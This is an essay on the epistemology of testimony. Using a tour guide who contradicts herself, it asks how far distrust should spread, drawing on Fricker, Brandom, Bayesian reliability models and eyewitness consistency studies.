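The last step also depends on what the visitor expected. If he already assumed that the guide gets about one opening time in ten wrong, he has learned where one of her mistakes may be, but not that she makes more than he thought. The contradiction undercuts her other claims only if it lowers his opinion of whatever she relied on.

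Even then, the doubt extends only to claims that the guide produced in the same way. The red lamps in the widget factory are a reason to doubt that the widgets are red, but not that there are six of them. The observer uses his eyes for both judgements, but red light interferes only with the one about colour. An old leaflet likewise casts doubt only on what she took from it.

Someone who favours global loss can reasonably reply that all ten statements came about in the same way, because the guide made them all. The process behind her museum remarks can be correctly described as "the guide talking", "the guide recalling opening hours" or "the guide recalling the museum's Monday hours". Epistemologists call this difficulty the *generality problem*. It troubles any theory on which a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it, because the same process can be reliable under one description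 and unreliable under another.

The best description is one that would explain the mistake. "The guide was talking" does not explain why she got the museum's hours wrong, since she was also talking when she got other things right. If she had relied on an old leaflet, that would explain it, and the visitor should expect more mistakes about hours. If she has been drinking since breakfast, that would explain it too, and he should doubt nearly everything she has said that morning. Fricker's view supports choosing descriptions this way. She calls testimony "a rag-bag category" as far as its likely truth is concerned, because people's accuracy depends on the subject and on how well placed they are to know about it.

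Fricker also separates strong evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from circumstances that only raise the question. The guide's contradiction about the museum proves that she was untrustworthy at least once, but it only raises the question of whether she is trustworthy about the castle. If hearers have a right to trust a speaker until they find strong evidence against her, they may go on believing the guide about the castle. On Fricker's own view, they must first look into whether she is trustworthy there.

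### A slip, a bad memory and a lie

Suppose the guide knows that the museum opens on Sundays and closes on Mondays, but says "Mondays" when she means "Sundays". She has no false belief and doesn't want to mislead anyone. Slips of the tongue can affect anything a person says, so by the argument above, the doubt should extend to all ten of her statements. In a sense it does, but people rarely make such slips and the visitor already knew that she might, so the doubt is too small to change what anyone should believe.

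A bad memory for dates has nearly the opposite effect. Suppose the guide never contradicts herself about the museum, but dates the town hall to 1620 in the morning and to 1640 after lunch. The visitor should become much more doubtful of any other year she gives from memory, but not of what she says about the soup or the bus. Nor should he necessarily doubt every claim about the past, because his doubt should depend on how she got the information, which only partly matches the subject. If she says the stone bridge is older than the town hall because she has seen it in a painting of the empty square, she isn't relying on her memory for years. And if the builders carved "1620" over the town hall door, he can trust her when she reads it aloud.

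How far a lie should reduce trust depends on the liar's motive. Someone willing to deceive can do it on any subject, but most liars lie for a reason. If the guide is taking the café's commission, the visitor should doubt her praise of the soup, but the café gains nothing if he gets the age of the bridge wrong. If he can find no motive, or she seems to enjoy misleading tourists, he can't tell which subjects are safe, and a general loss of trust is justified.

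Fricker thinks a hearer can sometimes recognise a sincere remark even from someone he knows often lies. Given the doubts about how well people detect lies, the speaker's motive is a better guide when the hearer can discover it.

Lies also differ from the other two cases because they make it harder to find out how far the doubt should extend. If the guide has a bad memory for dates, she can say, "I'm hopeless with dates, but I do know the bus times." The visitor can believe this, because her bad memory doesn't give her a reason to misdescribe it. After a lie, she may have a reason to falsify her explanation too. She could admit to a small commission and conceal a larger one. The visitor may therefore have to distrust her even on subjects where she is being honest.

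### Trust placed in a person

The argument so far treats the guide as a source of evidence, much like a thermometer that may be faulty on cold days. Defenders of the *assurance view*, including the philosophers Edward Hinchman and Richard Moran, think this leaves out what is distinctive about telling someone something. When the guide tells the visitor that the museum is open, she gives him her word.

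Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, treats telling as an invitation. The speaker intends the hearer to become entitled to believe what she says simply by recognising this intention. He need not first collect evidence that she is reliable. Other things he knows can still defeat this entitlement.

Hinchman supports this by comparing two situations. In one, a woman tells a man that it is noon, and he doesn't regard her as having given him any reason to believe it. In the other, he overhears her telling someone else and responds the same way. She can feel slighted in the first but not necessarily in the second, although her words are the same. According to Hinchman, this is because the man turned down an invitation only when she was speaking to him.

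The speaker also takes on a responsibility. If someone challenges the hearer about what she told him, he may turn to her for a reason to believe it. If she can't give one, he can complain that she misled him. An eavesdropper who believed her can't make that complaint.

On this view, a contradiction might lead to global loss of entitlement because the visitor trusted the guide, and not just her leaflet. If she has let him down, it seems natural for him to trust her less in general. People talk this way about friends who have deceived them.

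But Hinchman's own exceptions suggest that a hearer can doubt what a speaker says without slighting her. If the man had seen the woman bang her watch against a lamp post, he could doubt that it was noon because he doubted her watch. He could also distrust a third person she had relied on, yet accept that she was reasonable to believe that person. Likewise, if a guide relies on an old leaflet, the visitor can refuse to believe what she says about the museum and the castle while still trusting her as a person.

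She also invited him to believe each of her two museum remarks, and he cannot accept both invitations. She has no right to feel slighted when he declines one. Until he knows which to accept, he can reasonably decline both without declining her invitation to believe her about the bridge. If she lied about the museum, however, he has a grievance against her and not just against her source of information. He may then refuse her further invitations even on subjects where he expects her to be accurate, as someone might stop borrowing money from an honest lender who had once insulted him.

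That refusal concerns how he wants to deal with her, and it doesn't make her statements less likely to be true. Suppose the guide tells one visitor that the museum is open on Mondays and another that it is closed, and the two compare notes. Neither has received conflicting invitations to trust her, so neither can complain that she told him both things. Yet they now have the same evidence that she is unreliable about the museum as a single visitor who heard both remarks would have. The assurance view may explain why the guide owes an explanation, and to whom. It gives no good reason to extend the doubt beyond what the evidence supports, except where the evidence is of bad faith.

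### Brandom's scorekeeping

The American philosopher Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), also holds speakers responsible for what they assert. He describes conversation as a game of giving and asking for reasons. Riesenfeld (2014), in *Brandom and the Boy Who Cried Wolf*, explains Brandom's comparison with baseball, in which each move changes the score. In conversation, everyone keeps track of what each speaker is committed and entitled to. Scorekeepers can make mistakes. A visitor who mishears "Sundays" as "Mondays" may wrongly conclude that the guide has contradicted herself.

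A *commitment* is a claim that a speaker has taken on, together with whatever follows from it. Someone who says that today is Thursday is also committed to tomorrow being Friday, whether or not she has thought about it. An *entitlement*, in Brandom's game, is the speaker's standing to make the claim. People often commit themselves to claims they are not entitled to make.

Brandom calls two claims incompatible if commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other. When the guide says that the museum is open on Mondays and later says that it is closed on Mondays, she loses her entitlement to both claims. She is still committed to both, so the visitor can ask her to answer for what she said.

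The date of the town hall is compatible with both museum remarks, so she keeps her entitlement to it. She loses her entitlement to the two remarks and to any conclusion she based only on them. For example, if she told the visitor that he could see the museum's Roman coins next Monday, and her only reason was that the museum would be open, she loses her entitlement to that claim too.

Brandom also explains why nobody has to justify everything. In what he calls a *default and challenge structure*, speakers treat a person as entitled to many claims until someone challenges them. One way to challenge a claim is to assert something incompatible with it. The challenge has no special authority, and the challenger may have to defend it too. A speaker can defend her claim by giving reasons for it, or by referring the challenger to the person who told her.

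A guide who contradicts herself has in effect challenged both of her claims, since each is a reason to doubt the other. In Brandom's structure, people need to trace where an entitlement came from only when there is an actual conflict. The visitor's loss of entitlement is therefore close to local. The visitor may ask how the guide knows about the museum, but the contradiction alone doesn't oblige the guide to prove where she grew up.

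As with Rescher and Manor's method, though, the contradiction does not count against the castle's stated hours, even if they came from the same old leaflet. Brandom's rules do let the visitor challenge the hours separately by pointing to the leaflet.

### The boy who cried wolf

Brandom discusses two possible sanctions for someone who makes a claim without being entitled to it. He illustrates one with the fable of the boy who cried wolf. A shepherd boy twice calls out that a wolf is attacking, and each time the villagers run to help and find that he is joking. When a real wolf comes, nobody believes him. Brandom describes the punishment as the withdrawal of the boy's "franchise to have his performances treated as normatively significant". The boy can still shout, but his shouting no longer counts as a claim that gives anyone a reason to act.

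In Brandom's own model, the sanction applies only to the assertion at fault. When a speaker is entitled to a claim, others may repeat it on her authority and draw conclusions from it. If she is not entitled to it, nobody may rely on it, but her other assertions are unaffected. So the visitor can't tell his wife that the museum is open "because the guide says so", but he can still cite the guide about the bus.

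The fable is a poor model for the guide in several respects. The boy didn't contradict himself, since he said the same thing every time. The villagers looked for the wolf and found that his first two cries were false, and they knew that he had lied both times and why. This supports a stronger response than a single contradiction does, but it mainly supports distrusting his cries for help. If he had said that it was raining on the hill, the villagers would have had much less reason to ignore him. Taking away his standing to assert anything, in effect blacklisting him, goes well beyond the evidence.

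Withdrawing all trust from a speaker also removes his means of making amends, since an apology or a retraction is something he says. Under the narrower sanction, the guide can withdraw, explain or defend her remark, and the visitor can hold her to what she then says. People can hold a speaker to her commitments only if they still treat her as someone who can make them.

Riesenfeld uses the fable to criticise Brandom's conception of rules. She contrasts rules that people can break, such as "Borrowed money ought to be returned", with necessary ones, such as 2 + 2 = 4. Someone can get the sum wrong by mistake, but nobody can choose to disobey it. She argues that no rule can be both, but that Brandom needs his rules of inference to be. On her reading, he requires both that the boy ought to have told the truth and that he must have told it, and she takes the boy's exclusion from the game as a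 sign of this.

Riesenfeld's contrast helps with the question of how far trust should fall, though she isn't arguing about that herself. If honesty were necessary for taking part in the game, a liar would have stopped playing, and it would make sense to treat the boy's cries as noise. If honesty is a rule that players can break, the boy is still a player and owes the villagers an answer for breaking it. The second description fits the fable much better. The villagers were angry with the boy because they had understood his cries as claims.

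### How a speaker can recover entitlement

The guide can recover most simply by withdrawing one of her remarks about the museum, which Brandom's rules allow. If she gives up the claim that the museum is open, she no longer has a commitment that precludes entitlement to the claim that it is closed.

People also regain entitlements by learning more, without giving up any belief. Schaefer (2016), in *Brandom's Account of Reasoning*, argues that Brandom's rules make this impossible. In his example, a man believes there are potatoes in the house because he and his wife recently bought some. He begins to doubt it when he finds the potato basket empty, but believes it again when his wife tells him that she moved the potatoes to a cooler place. He still believes that they bought potatoes and that the basket is empty.

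Brandom gives a similar example. A dry, well-made match will light if someone strikes it. It won't light in a very strong electromagnetic field, but it will if it is also inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks such fields. Even then, it won't light if there is no oxygen in the room. Someone who learns these facts one by one changes their conclusion each time.

Schaefer's objection comes from the three kinds of relation that Brandom uses to keep score:

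- Some inferences preserve commitment. Anyone committed to "Fido is a dog" is committed to "Fido is a mammal", whatever else he believes.
- Others preserve entitlement, but only provisionally. Someone entitled to say that a person struck the match is entitled to conclude that it will light, unless he is committed to something incompatible with that.
- Incompatibility takes entitlement away. It is also permanent, in the sense that two incompatible sets of claims stay incompatible however many further claims anyone adds.

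New beliefs can remove a reasoner's entitlement to a conclusion only if they make his beliefs incompatible with it. "Someone struck the match and it is in a strong field" must therefore be incompatible with "the match will light". But adding the belief that the match is in a Faraday cage can't remove that incompatibility. The reasoner can regain his entitlement only by giving up his belief about the striking or the field, and both beliefs are true.

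This causes trouble for a hearer as well. Suppose the visitor believes that the castle closes at six because the guide said so, and then learns that she got the hours from an old leaflet. On Brandom's rules, he loses his entitlement only if what he has learned about the leaflet is incompatible with the castle's closing at six. But the leaflet's age is not evidence that the castle closes at some other time. If he then reads "Closes at 6" on a new notice at the castle gate, he should be able to believe it again, yet the incompatibility would remain for as long as he believes what he learned about the leaflet. The problem arises because Brandom's rules do not treat undercutting defeaters separately from incompatible beliefs.

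Schaefer rejects one possible defence, that the Faraday cage cancels the incompatibility itself. Suppose one person knows about the cage and another knows only about the striking and the field. The first should still judge that the second isn't entitled to expect a flame. To do so, he has to keep treating the field as a good reason against expecting one. The cage outweighs that reason for him, but it doesn't show that the reason was bad.

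Brandom allows a person who has endorsed neither of two incompatible claims to be entitled to both. Someone might have good evidence that a barn is on fire, such as smoke, and good evidence that it isn't, such as a silent alarm and heavy rain. Schaefer replies that this shows only that the person has good reasons on both sides, and that he should suspend judgement if they are about equally strong. Schaefer therefore revises Brandom's account so that no one can be entitled to both claims, and provisional inferences defeat each other when their conclusions conflict.

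He also needs a rule for when one inference defeats another. He proposes that this happens when their conclusions are incompatible, unless the second inference already takes all of the first one's premises into account. For example, the last Saturday before Christmas is a reason to expect a busy shopping mall, and a blizzard is a reason to expect a quiet one. Neither inference takes the other's premise into account, so they defeat each other. But the inference from the date alone would not defeat an inference from both the date and the blizzard to a quiet mall.

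This account handles the museum case well. The visitor could infer from her first remark that the museum is open and from her second that it is closed, but these inferences defeat each other, so he loses his entitlement to both conclusions. If she then explains that she first relied on an old leaflet and later checked the notice on the door, he can infer from both remarks and her explanation that the museum is closed. The first remark alone can't defeat this inference, because the inference already takes it into account. So he is again entitled to believe that the museum is closed, even though he remembers that she contradicted herself.

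The rule doesn't determine whether the longer inference is good, because that depends on whether he may believe her explanation. He normally may if he thinks she misread a leaflet. If he suspects the café is paying her, he should check the notice himself. The boy on the hill cannot regain the villagers' trust by explaining himself while they ignore everything he says, so he has to wait until one of them sees a wolf.

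## How far doubt should spread from one contradiction, in probabilities

After the guide contradicts herself about the museum, how much the visitor should doubt the castle's closing time depends on what he already expected of her. *Bayes' rule* can put a figure on that doubt. When evidence comes in, the rule multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If a careless guide is five times as likely to contradict herself as a careful one, a contradiction makes the odds that this guide is careless five times as high.

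### What happens to the disputed claim

Suppose the visitor asks the guide twice whether the museum is open on Mondays. Each of her answers has a probability *r* of being right, whatever her other answer was and whatever the truth is. She contradicts herself if she is right and then wrong, or wrong and then right. Each case has probability *r*(1 − *r*), so the total is 2*r*(1 − *r*). That is 9.5% for a guide who is right 95% of the time and 48% for one who is right 60% of the time. The maximum is 50%, for a guide who answers by tossing a coin.

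She says "open" and later "closed". If the museum is open, she was right and then wrong, with probability *r*(1 − *r*). If it is closed, she was wrong and then right, with probability (1 − *r*)*r*. These are equal, so the probability that the museum is open returns to what it was before she spoke. A visitor who first thought the museum was 70% likely to be open, because most museums in the region are, should return to 70%. He doesn't need to know *r*, because the two answers cancel whatever its value.

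The two answers cancel exactly only if she was equally reliable both times and equally likely to err in either direction. If she looked up the hours in between, and her reliability rose from 80% to 95%, her answers favour "closed" by almost five to one. Suppose instead that she tends to say "open" when unsure, so that she is right 95% of the time about open museums and 60% of the time about closed ones. Then "open" followed by "closed" has a probability of about 5% if the museum is open and 24% if it is closed, so the contradiction is evidence that it is closed.

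The question must also have only two possible answers. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, works through a fair lottery with 100 tickets. A witness who is 75% likely to be right says that ticket 1 won, which raises that ticket's probability from 1% to 75%. A second witness, just as credible and unaware of the first, says that ticket 2 won. Each of those tickets then has a probability of about 43%, and the other 98 share the remaining 14%. The arithmetic would be the same for one witness who gave both answers independently. Neither ticket falls back to 1%, because a mistaken witness could have named any of 99 losing tickets and was unlikely to pick that particular one. So if the guide says that the museum opens at nine and later that it opens at ten, the visitor can still conclude that it probably opens at one of those times.

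### A careful guide or a careless one

To work out how much the contradiction should affect his trust in the guide's other statements, the visitor needs some idea of what sort of guide she might be. Suppose he thinks there is an 80% chance that she is careful, with a reliability of 0.95 on every subject, and a 20% chance that she is careless, with a reliability of 0.6. Her expected reliability is the probability-weighted average, 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.88.

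Then she contradicts herself. The probability that she is careful and does so is 0.8 × 0.095, or 0.076, and the probability that she is careless and does so is 0.2 × 0.48, or 0.096. The probability that she is careful therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.076 / (0.076 + 0.096), or about 0.44. Each further contradiction on a new question lowers it again.

| Contradictions | Probability that she is careful | Expected reliability on other questions |
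|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.61 |

Suppose the visitor initially gave a 50% chance to each of two claims, that the museum was open on Mondays and that the castle stayed open until six. The guide's word raised each to 88%. After the guide contradicts himself about the museum, that claim falls back to 50% and the castle claim falls to 75%, so the contradiction mostly reduces confidence in the museum claim but also considerably reduces confidence in the other.

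If the visitor instead learns from the notice on the museum door that a single statement of hers was false, the chance that she is careful drops to 0.33 and her expected reliability to 0.72, both slightly lower than after a contradiction. A contradiction on a yes-or-no question is weaker evidence against her because one of the two answers must be right. The blame measure of Cholvy and colleagues does not capture this difference because it treats the two faults as equal.

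Contradictions also never give the visitor a reason to believe the opposite of what the guide says. A guide who is wrong nine times out of ten contradicts herself as often as one who is right nine times out of ten, because the chance of a contradiction, 2*r*(1 − *r*), is the same for both. A long run of contradictions is evidence that her answers are close to coin tosses.

### How the assumptions decide the verdict

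The drop from 0.88 to 0.75 depends heavily on the two types of guide the visitor had in mind. If he knew for certain that her reliability was 0.88, he would expect her to contradict herself on about 21% of the questions he asked twice. He would learn nothing about her reliability from seeing her do it, and he would trust her about the castle as much as before. Such certainty is sensible for a medical test that thousands of patients have taken, but absurd for a guide he met this morning, because he would have to keep the same opinion of her even after twenty contradictions in a row.

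Most people's opinions of a speaker fall somewhere in between. Suppose the visitor's figure of 0.88 comes from a record in which 22 of the speaker's 25 statements checked out. A simple way to update it is to count the contradiction as one more right statement and one more wrong one, which makes 23 out of 27, or 0.85. If the record had been 220 out of 250, the figure would barely change. A contradiction therefore lowers the visitor's trust less when it comes from an old acquaintance than when it comes from a stranger, even if the visitor trusted both equally at first.

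Models at the other extreme allow only perfect sources and useless ones. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, by Bovens and Hartmann, studies scientific instruments that are either fully reliable, and always report the truth, or *randomisers*, whose reports are unrelated to the truth. If the guide were such a source, even a visitor who was 99% sure that she was fully reliable would have to drop to zero after one contradiction, because a fully reliable source cannot contradict itself. Her other statements would become worthless, and no later evidence could restore the visitor's trust, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero.

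Bovens and Hartmann introduce the split as an idealisation that makes their calculations on instruments manageable. McGrew objects to using such models for witnesses, because it is wrong to give practically any real witness a high probability of perfect reliability, even one with a good record, and because imperfect witnesses seldom answer at random. Most are trying to tell the truth with limited eyesight or memory, and even someone trying to avoid the truth isn't answering at random. The objection seems right, and it means that trust collapses totally because of how the models define "reliable", and would do so for any honest person who made one slip.

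Another model by Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, gives the opposite result. Its sources are imperfect but better than randomisers, because each is more likely to affirm a true claim than a false one. The hearer treats both probabilities as fixed, so if he applied this model to the guide, no contradiction could change his opinion of her.

All these calculations assume that the guide is equally reliable on every subject. If her reliability varies by subject, how far doubt should spread depends on the *correlation* between subjects, which is 0 if her carefulness about opening hours is unrelated to her carefulness about dates and 1 if the two always go together. In the example, her expected reliability about the town hall after one contradiction about the museum is 0.88 minus 0.125 times the correlation. That gives 0.88 if the correlation is 0, 0.82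 if it is 0.5, and 0.75 if it is 1. Local, domain-wide and global loss of trust correspond to different correlations in this formula. The visitor can't work out the correlation from the contradiction, but researchers can measure it in witnesses by studying how their errors cluster.

### Causes of contradiction and the spread each predicts

The visitor can often guess the correlation more accurately by asking what caused the contradiction. At least five causes are common enough to consider.

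| Cause | How the contradiction comes about | Where to expect further errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance error | She makes a slip of the kind that everyone makes now and then | Nowhere in particular, and no more than before |
| Carelessness | She answers without thinking or checking | Anything that takes care to get right |
| Ignorance of one subject | She doesn't know, and guesses each time | That subject only |
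| Lying | She says what suits her, then forgets it or no longer needs it | Wherever she gains from a false belief |
| Answering to please | She gives each questioner the answer he seems to want | Any subject, if the question reveals what he hopes to hear |

Jellema (2022), in *Eyewitness evaluation through inference to the best explanation*, recommends roughly this method for judging witnesses. If a police report records that a robber wore a red shirt, an investigator should compare explanations of the statement. The witness may have seen the shirt clearly, misremembered it under stress, or lied to frame someone, or the officer may have written it down wrong. The visitor should likewise consider that he misheard the guide, in which case she never contradicted herself. Jellema adds that a general explanation such as "the witness is lying" is hard to test, while a detailed one makes predictions.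 If the café next to the museum is paying the guide to send people that way, she will probably find a reason to mention the café too.

Doubt spreads less when the contradiction may have a local cause. Suppose the visitor adds a third possibility to the original two, that the guide is careful in general but knows nothing about the museum and guesses. He gives this a 10% chance, with 70% for a guide who is careful about everything and 20% for a careless one. Her expected reliability about the bus still starts at 0.88. After one contradiction about the museum it falls to 0.79, compared with 0.75 with only the original two possibilities, because her ignorance of the museum may explain the contradiction.

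If she next contradicts herself on another question about the museum, her expected reliability about the bus falls to 0.74. If the second contradiction is about the castle instead, it falls to 0.67, though the number of contradictions is the same. Two contradictions on one subject may both come from one gap in her knowledge, but contradictions across several subjects are hard to explain without general carelessness.

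A contradiction is weaker evidence of planned deception than of carelessness, because a liar with a good memory repeats her lie and so contradicts herself less often than someone who guesses. But a motive to lie can help the visitor decide which of the guide's two remarks to believe. In another of McGrew's lotteries, the witness's brother owns ticket 1 and has threatened to harm her if she doesn't announce it as the winner, but she dislikes lying and fears prosecution. Before she speaks, McGrew puts the chance that she will tell the truth at about 75%. That chance falls to 8% if she names her brother's ticket and rises to 83% if she names another. Similarly, if the café profits when visitors walk to the museum on a Monday, the guide's statement that the museum is closed deserves more belief than her statement that it is open.

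A guide who answers to please visitors will contradict herself if one asks, "It's open on Mondays, isn't it?" and another asks, "I suppose it's closed on Mondays?" If a visitor's questions always lean the same way, the guide's answers may be consistent and still worthless. A visitor can guard against this by asking neutral questions or by asking the same question again with the opposite slant.

Bovens and Hartmann found the same kind of effect in instruments. Suppose an instrument is probably unreliable and, if unreliable, nearly always gives a positive result. A scientist uses it to test one consequence of a hypothesis, gets a positive result and becomes more confident in the hypothesis. She then uses it to test a second consequence and gets another positive result. If the tests are weak, her confidence should now fall, because two positive results suggest that the instrument would give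 a positive result whether or not the consequence was true.

### Why consistency may earn little credit

If contradictions count against a source, consistency should count in its favour, and it does when the answers are independent. A careful guide gives the same answer twice about 90% of the time and a careless one 52%, so one consistent pair of answers raises the chance that she is careful from 0.80 to 0.87. Three such pairs make up for one contradiction.

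Speakers rarely answer the same question twice independently, though. The guide may remember what she said an hour ago and repeat it. Suppose she repeats her first answer nine times out of ten and otherwise thinks the question through again. A careful guide will then be consistent 99% of the time and a careless one 95% of the time, so a consistent pair of answers now raises the chance that she is careful only from 0.80 to 0.81.

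A contradiction, however, keeps its full force. Both types of guide now contradict themselves a tenth as often as before, so a careless one is still about five times as likely to do it, and the chance that she is careful still drops to 0.44. A source that mostly repeats itself has little to gain from agreeing with itself and just as much to lose from a contradiction. (This assumes that careful and careless guides are equally prone to repeating themselves. If careful guides remember their answers better, a contradiction counts against her even more.)

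In the extreme case, an unreliable source makes the same mistake every time. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) contrasts Bovens and Hartmann's randomisers with an earlier model by Claveau in which an unreliable instrument has a fixed bias. The guide who reads from an old leaflet is like Claveau's instrument, and we cannot tell from her consistency whether her leaflet is up to date.

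When an unreliable source answers at random, by contrast, a repeated report can be stronger evidence than a second opinion. Bovens and Hartmann compare a second positive report from the same instrument with one from a separate, independent instrument. Let *R* be the probability that an instrument is reliable and *a* the probability that an unreliable one gives a positive report. The second report from the same instrument supports the hypothesis more strongly if 2(1 − *a*)(1 − *R*) is greater than 1. With *R* at 0.3 and *a* at 0.1, it is 1.26. An unreliable instrument that seldom gives positive reports is unlikely to give two in a row, so the repetition is good evidence that the instrument is reliable. If unreliable instruments give positive reports half the time, two instruments are always better than one. Repetition has this advantage only if an unreliable instrument's reports are random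 each time, which is not true of a guide with a memory.

### Whether people revise their view of a source from what it says

The calculations describe what a hearer ought to do. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested whether people actually change their opinion of a source because of what it says. Their tests used surprising claims, not contradictions.

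In one experiment, 131 people, recruited largely through Lund University in Sweden, read about sources on six topics and rated each source's reliability from 0 to 10. They then read a claim by each source and rated the source again. For example, some participants read that a source named Michael was a clinical nurse specialist, and others that he was a drug addict. Some then read his claim that one of the best remedies for a severe cough is plenty to drink, and others his claim that it is valium. Expected claims raised the ratings by 0.45 points on average, and unexpected claims lowered them by 1.12.

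In a repeat with 79 online participants, ratings rose by a similar amount, 0.51 points, after expected claims. They fell by only 0.20 points after unexpected claims, with a plausible range from a fall of 0.64 to a rise of 0.22, so it is unclear whether unexpected claims lower ratings.

The experiment closest to the visitor's problem had 416 participants and did not mention reliability. They read that Michael had told someone about a cough remedy and later said a new medicine called Fluentem could prevent heart attacks and strokes. They rated only how convincing they found the claim about Fluentem. Ratings were 0.64 points higher when Michael's first claim was expected than when it was unexpected. A third group, which read no first claim, gave ratings close to those of the expected group and 0.56 points above those of the unexpected group, but neither of the third group's comparisons was conclusive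 by the researchers' own standard.

People do carry an impression from one statement to the next without prompting, but the effect is modest. The evidence is mainly for spread within a domain, because the second claim was always close in subject to the first. A nurse moved from coughs to heart attacks, and a racing reporter from horses to yachts. The experiments didn't test whether doubt spreads to unrelated subjects, such as from the nurse's bad advice about valium to her home address. Collins and colleagues also note that participants found the surprising claims unlikely but did not know them to be false. A contradiction proves that something was false, so it might have a larger effect, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

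They also asked how the source affected belief in the claim. Reliable sources made claims more convincing, by 1.84 points among 99 participants in one experiment and 2.23 among 79 in another. Unreliable sources made claims less convincing than they were with no source, by 0.72 and 1.73 points. People seem to have treated an unreliable source's support as evidence against the claim. It would be a mistake to treat a guide this way merely because she contradicted herself, since her contradictions suggest at worst that she is guessing. The result fits poorly with Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which an unreliable source is uninformative. However, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for that model in an experiment on how people revise their opinion of independent and partly dependent sources.

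### How lost credibility can return

A source can lose credibility by making an unlikely claim and regain it when someone else confirms the claim. McGrew describes another lottery in which ticket 1 has a 75% chance of having won and again belongs to the witness's brother. Before she speaks, there is an 82.5% chance that she will tell the truth. She names ticket 2. Because ticket 2 was so unlikely to have won, the chance that she told the truth falls to about 56%. Then a second, independent witness, who is 75% likely to be right, also names ticket 2, and the chance that she told the truth rises to 99.7%, higher than the 82.5% before she spoke.

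The recovery is so large partly because two mistaken witnesses would seldom pick the same wrong ticket out of 100. If there had been only two possible answers, the second witness would have raised the figure from 56% to about 79%.

Confirmation doesn't help the guide in the same way. Suppose a shopkeeper confirms that the museum is closed on Mondays. The visitor now knows which of the guide's remarks to believe, but he already knew that one was right and one was wrong. In the careful-or-careless example, learning which remark was right leaves the chance that she is careful at 0.44. McGrew's witness was only suspected of an error, and the second witness removed that suspicion, but the guide has certainly made an error.

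She can regain trust by being right about other things. A careful guide would get each statement right with probability 0.95 and a careless one with probability 0.6, so each statement that the visitor checks and finds true raises the chance that she is careful. After three such statements that chance is 0.76, and after four it is 0.83, slightly above where it started. Statements that either kind of guide would get right, such as what street she grew up on, raise it much less.

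This calculation assumes that the guide's accuracy about the castle indicates her accuracy about the bus. McGrew is cautious about that step. Bayes' rule can give the probability that a witness told the truth on one occasion, but applying the result to another requires a separate judgement that the two occasions are alike in relevant ways. If the contradiction came from ignorance of the museum, four correct statements about the castle would do little to restore the guide's credibility on the museum. How credible she must be before the visitor should rely on her again depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do him.

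## Whether witnesses who contradict themselves are wrong about the rest

Psychologists have measured how strongly one error by a person predicts others, mostly by studying witnesses to crimes. A witness who says that a robber was clean-shaven and later says that the robber had a beard has contradicted himself much as the guide did. In an experiment, the researchers have the robbery on film, so they can check what the witness said about the beard and everything else.

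### Two interviews about one crime

In the usual experiment, people watch a filmed crime or a staged quarrel. A researcher asks them about it soon afterwards, and again up to two weeks later. The researchers compare each person's two accounts and sort the statements into four types. A *consistent* statement is the same both times, and a *contradictory* one changes, such as when a witness first says the culprit had a beard and later says he didn't. A *new* statement appears only in the second account, and a *dropped* one only in the first. Accuracy is the share of a witness's statements that are correct, so leaving out a detail such as a gun doesn't lower it.

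Gilbert and Fisher (2006), in *The effects of varied retrieval cues on reminiscence in eyewitness memory*, showed 168 psychology students a three-minute film of a robbery. The students wrote down all they could remember, and did so again 48 hours later. Gilbert and Fisher asked some simply to describe the robbery, and others to go through it forwards, backwards, or from the point of view of the robber or a police officer. In the second account, 98% of the students gave at least two details that they had left out of the first. They added more new details when the instructions for the two accounts differed, presumably because recalling the robbery in a different way reminded them of new things.

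*Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews* (Krix, Sauerland and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar experiment in which 84 German police students watched a wallet being stolen and described the theft about half an hour later and again after a week. The table gives the percentage of statements of each type that were correct. The figures for Gilbert and Fisher come from *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory*, a later paper on interviewing.

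| Type of statement | Gilbert and Fisher | Krix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 95% | 92% |
| Dropped | 93% | 86% |
| New | 87% | 86% |
| Contradictory | 49% | 40% |

Only the contradictory statements were much less accurate than the rest. Details that witnesses added or dropped between accounts were nearly as accurate as consistent ones. These changes aren't contradictions, because a witness who leaves something out has not denied it, though a lawyer might still call them inconsistencies.

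The 49% is an average over both versions of each contradictory statement. At most one version can be right, so the average could not have exceeded 50%, and 49% means that one version was right in nearly every case. Krix and colleagues counted only the second version, which was right 40% of the time. The later answer was therefore no better than the earlier one and may have been worse, although the figure varied widely from witness to witness. These results give a visitor no reason to believe the guide's second remark about the museum merely because it is more recent, and he would need some reason to think that she had looked it up.

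### Comparing witnesses instead of statements

In most of the early experiments, the witnesses who contradicted themselves most were only slightly less accurate overall, even though contradictory statements are themselves so inaccurate. The correlation between how often witnesses contradicted themselves and how inaccurate they were overall was generally between 0 and 0.35. It made little difference whether the contradictions concerned central or minor features of the crime.

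In one of these experiments, reported in *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy* (1999), witnesses saw a film of a robbery and gave two interviews two weeks apart. No single measure of consistency explained more than 10% of the variance in witnesses' overall accuracy. But the number of contradictions and the general agreement between the interviews predicted accuracy better together than either did alone.

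Explaining 10% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32. If both scores follow a bell curve, a witness from the more contradictory half of the group has about a 60% chance of being in the less accurate half, compared with 50% for a witness chosen at random.

Krix and colleagues found a stronger relationship, with a correlation of 0.50 between the number of contradictions and inaccuracy in the second account. Some of that is automatic, because the contradictory details count towards the total. When they left those details out, the correlation fell to 0.32. The visitor needs this lower figure, since he wants to know about the castle and not the museum. It is a rough estimate because the study had only 84 witnesses, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5.

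Even a correlation of 0.50 may matter little in practice. The police students averaged 86% accuracy in the second account, with a standard deviation of about five points. At that correlation, a student whose number of contradictions was one standard deviation above average would be expected to score about 84%. It would be odd to accept an average witness's testimony but discard this one's over so small a difference.

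### Why one error says little about the next

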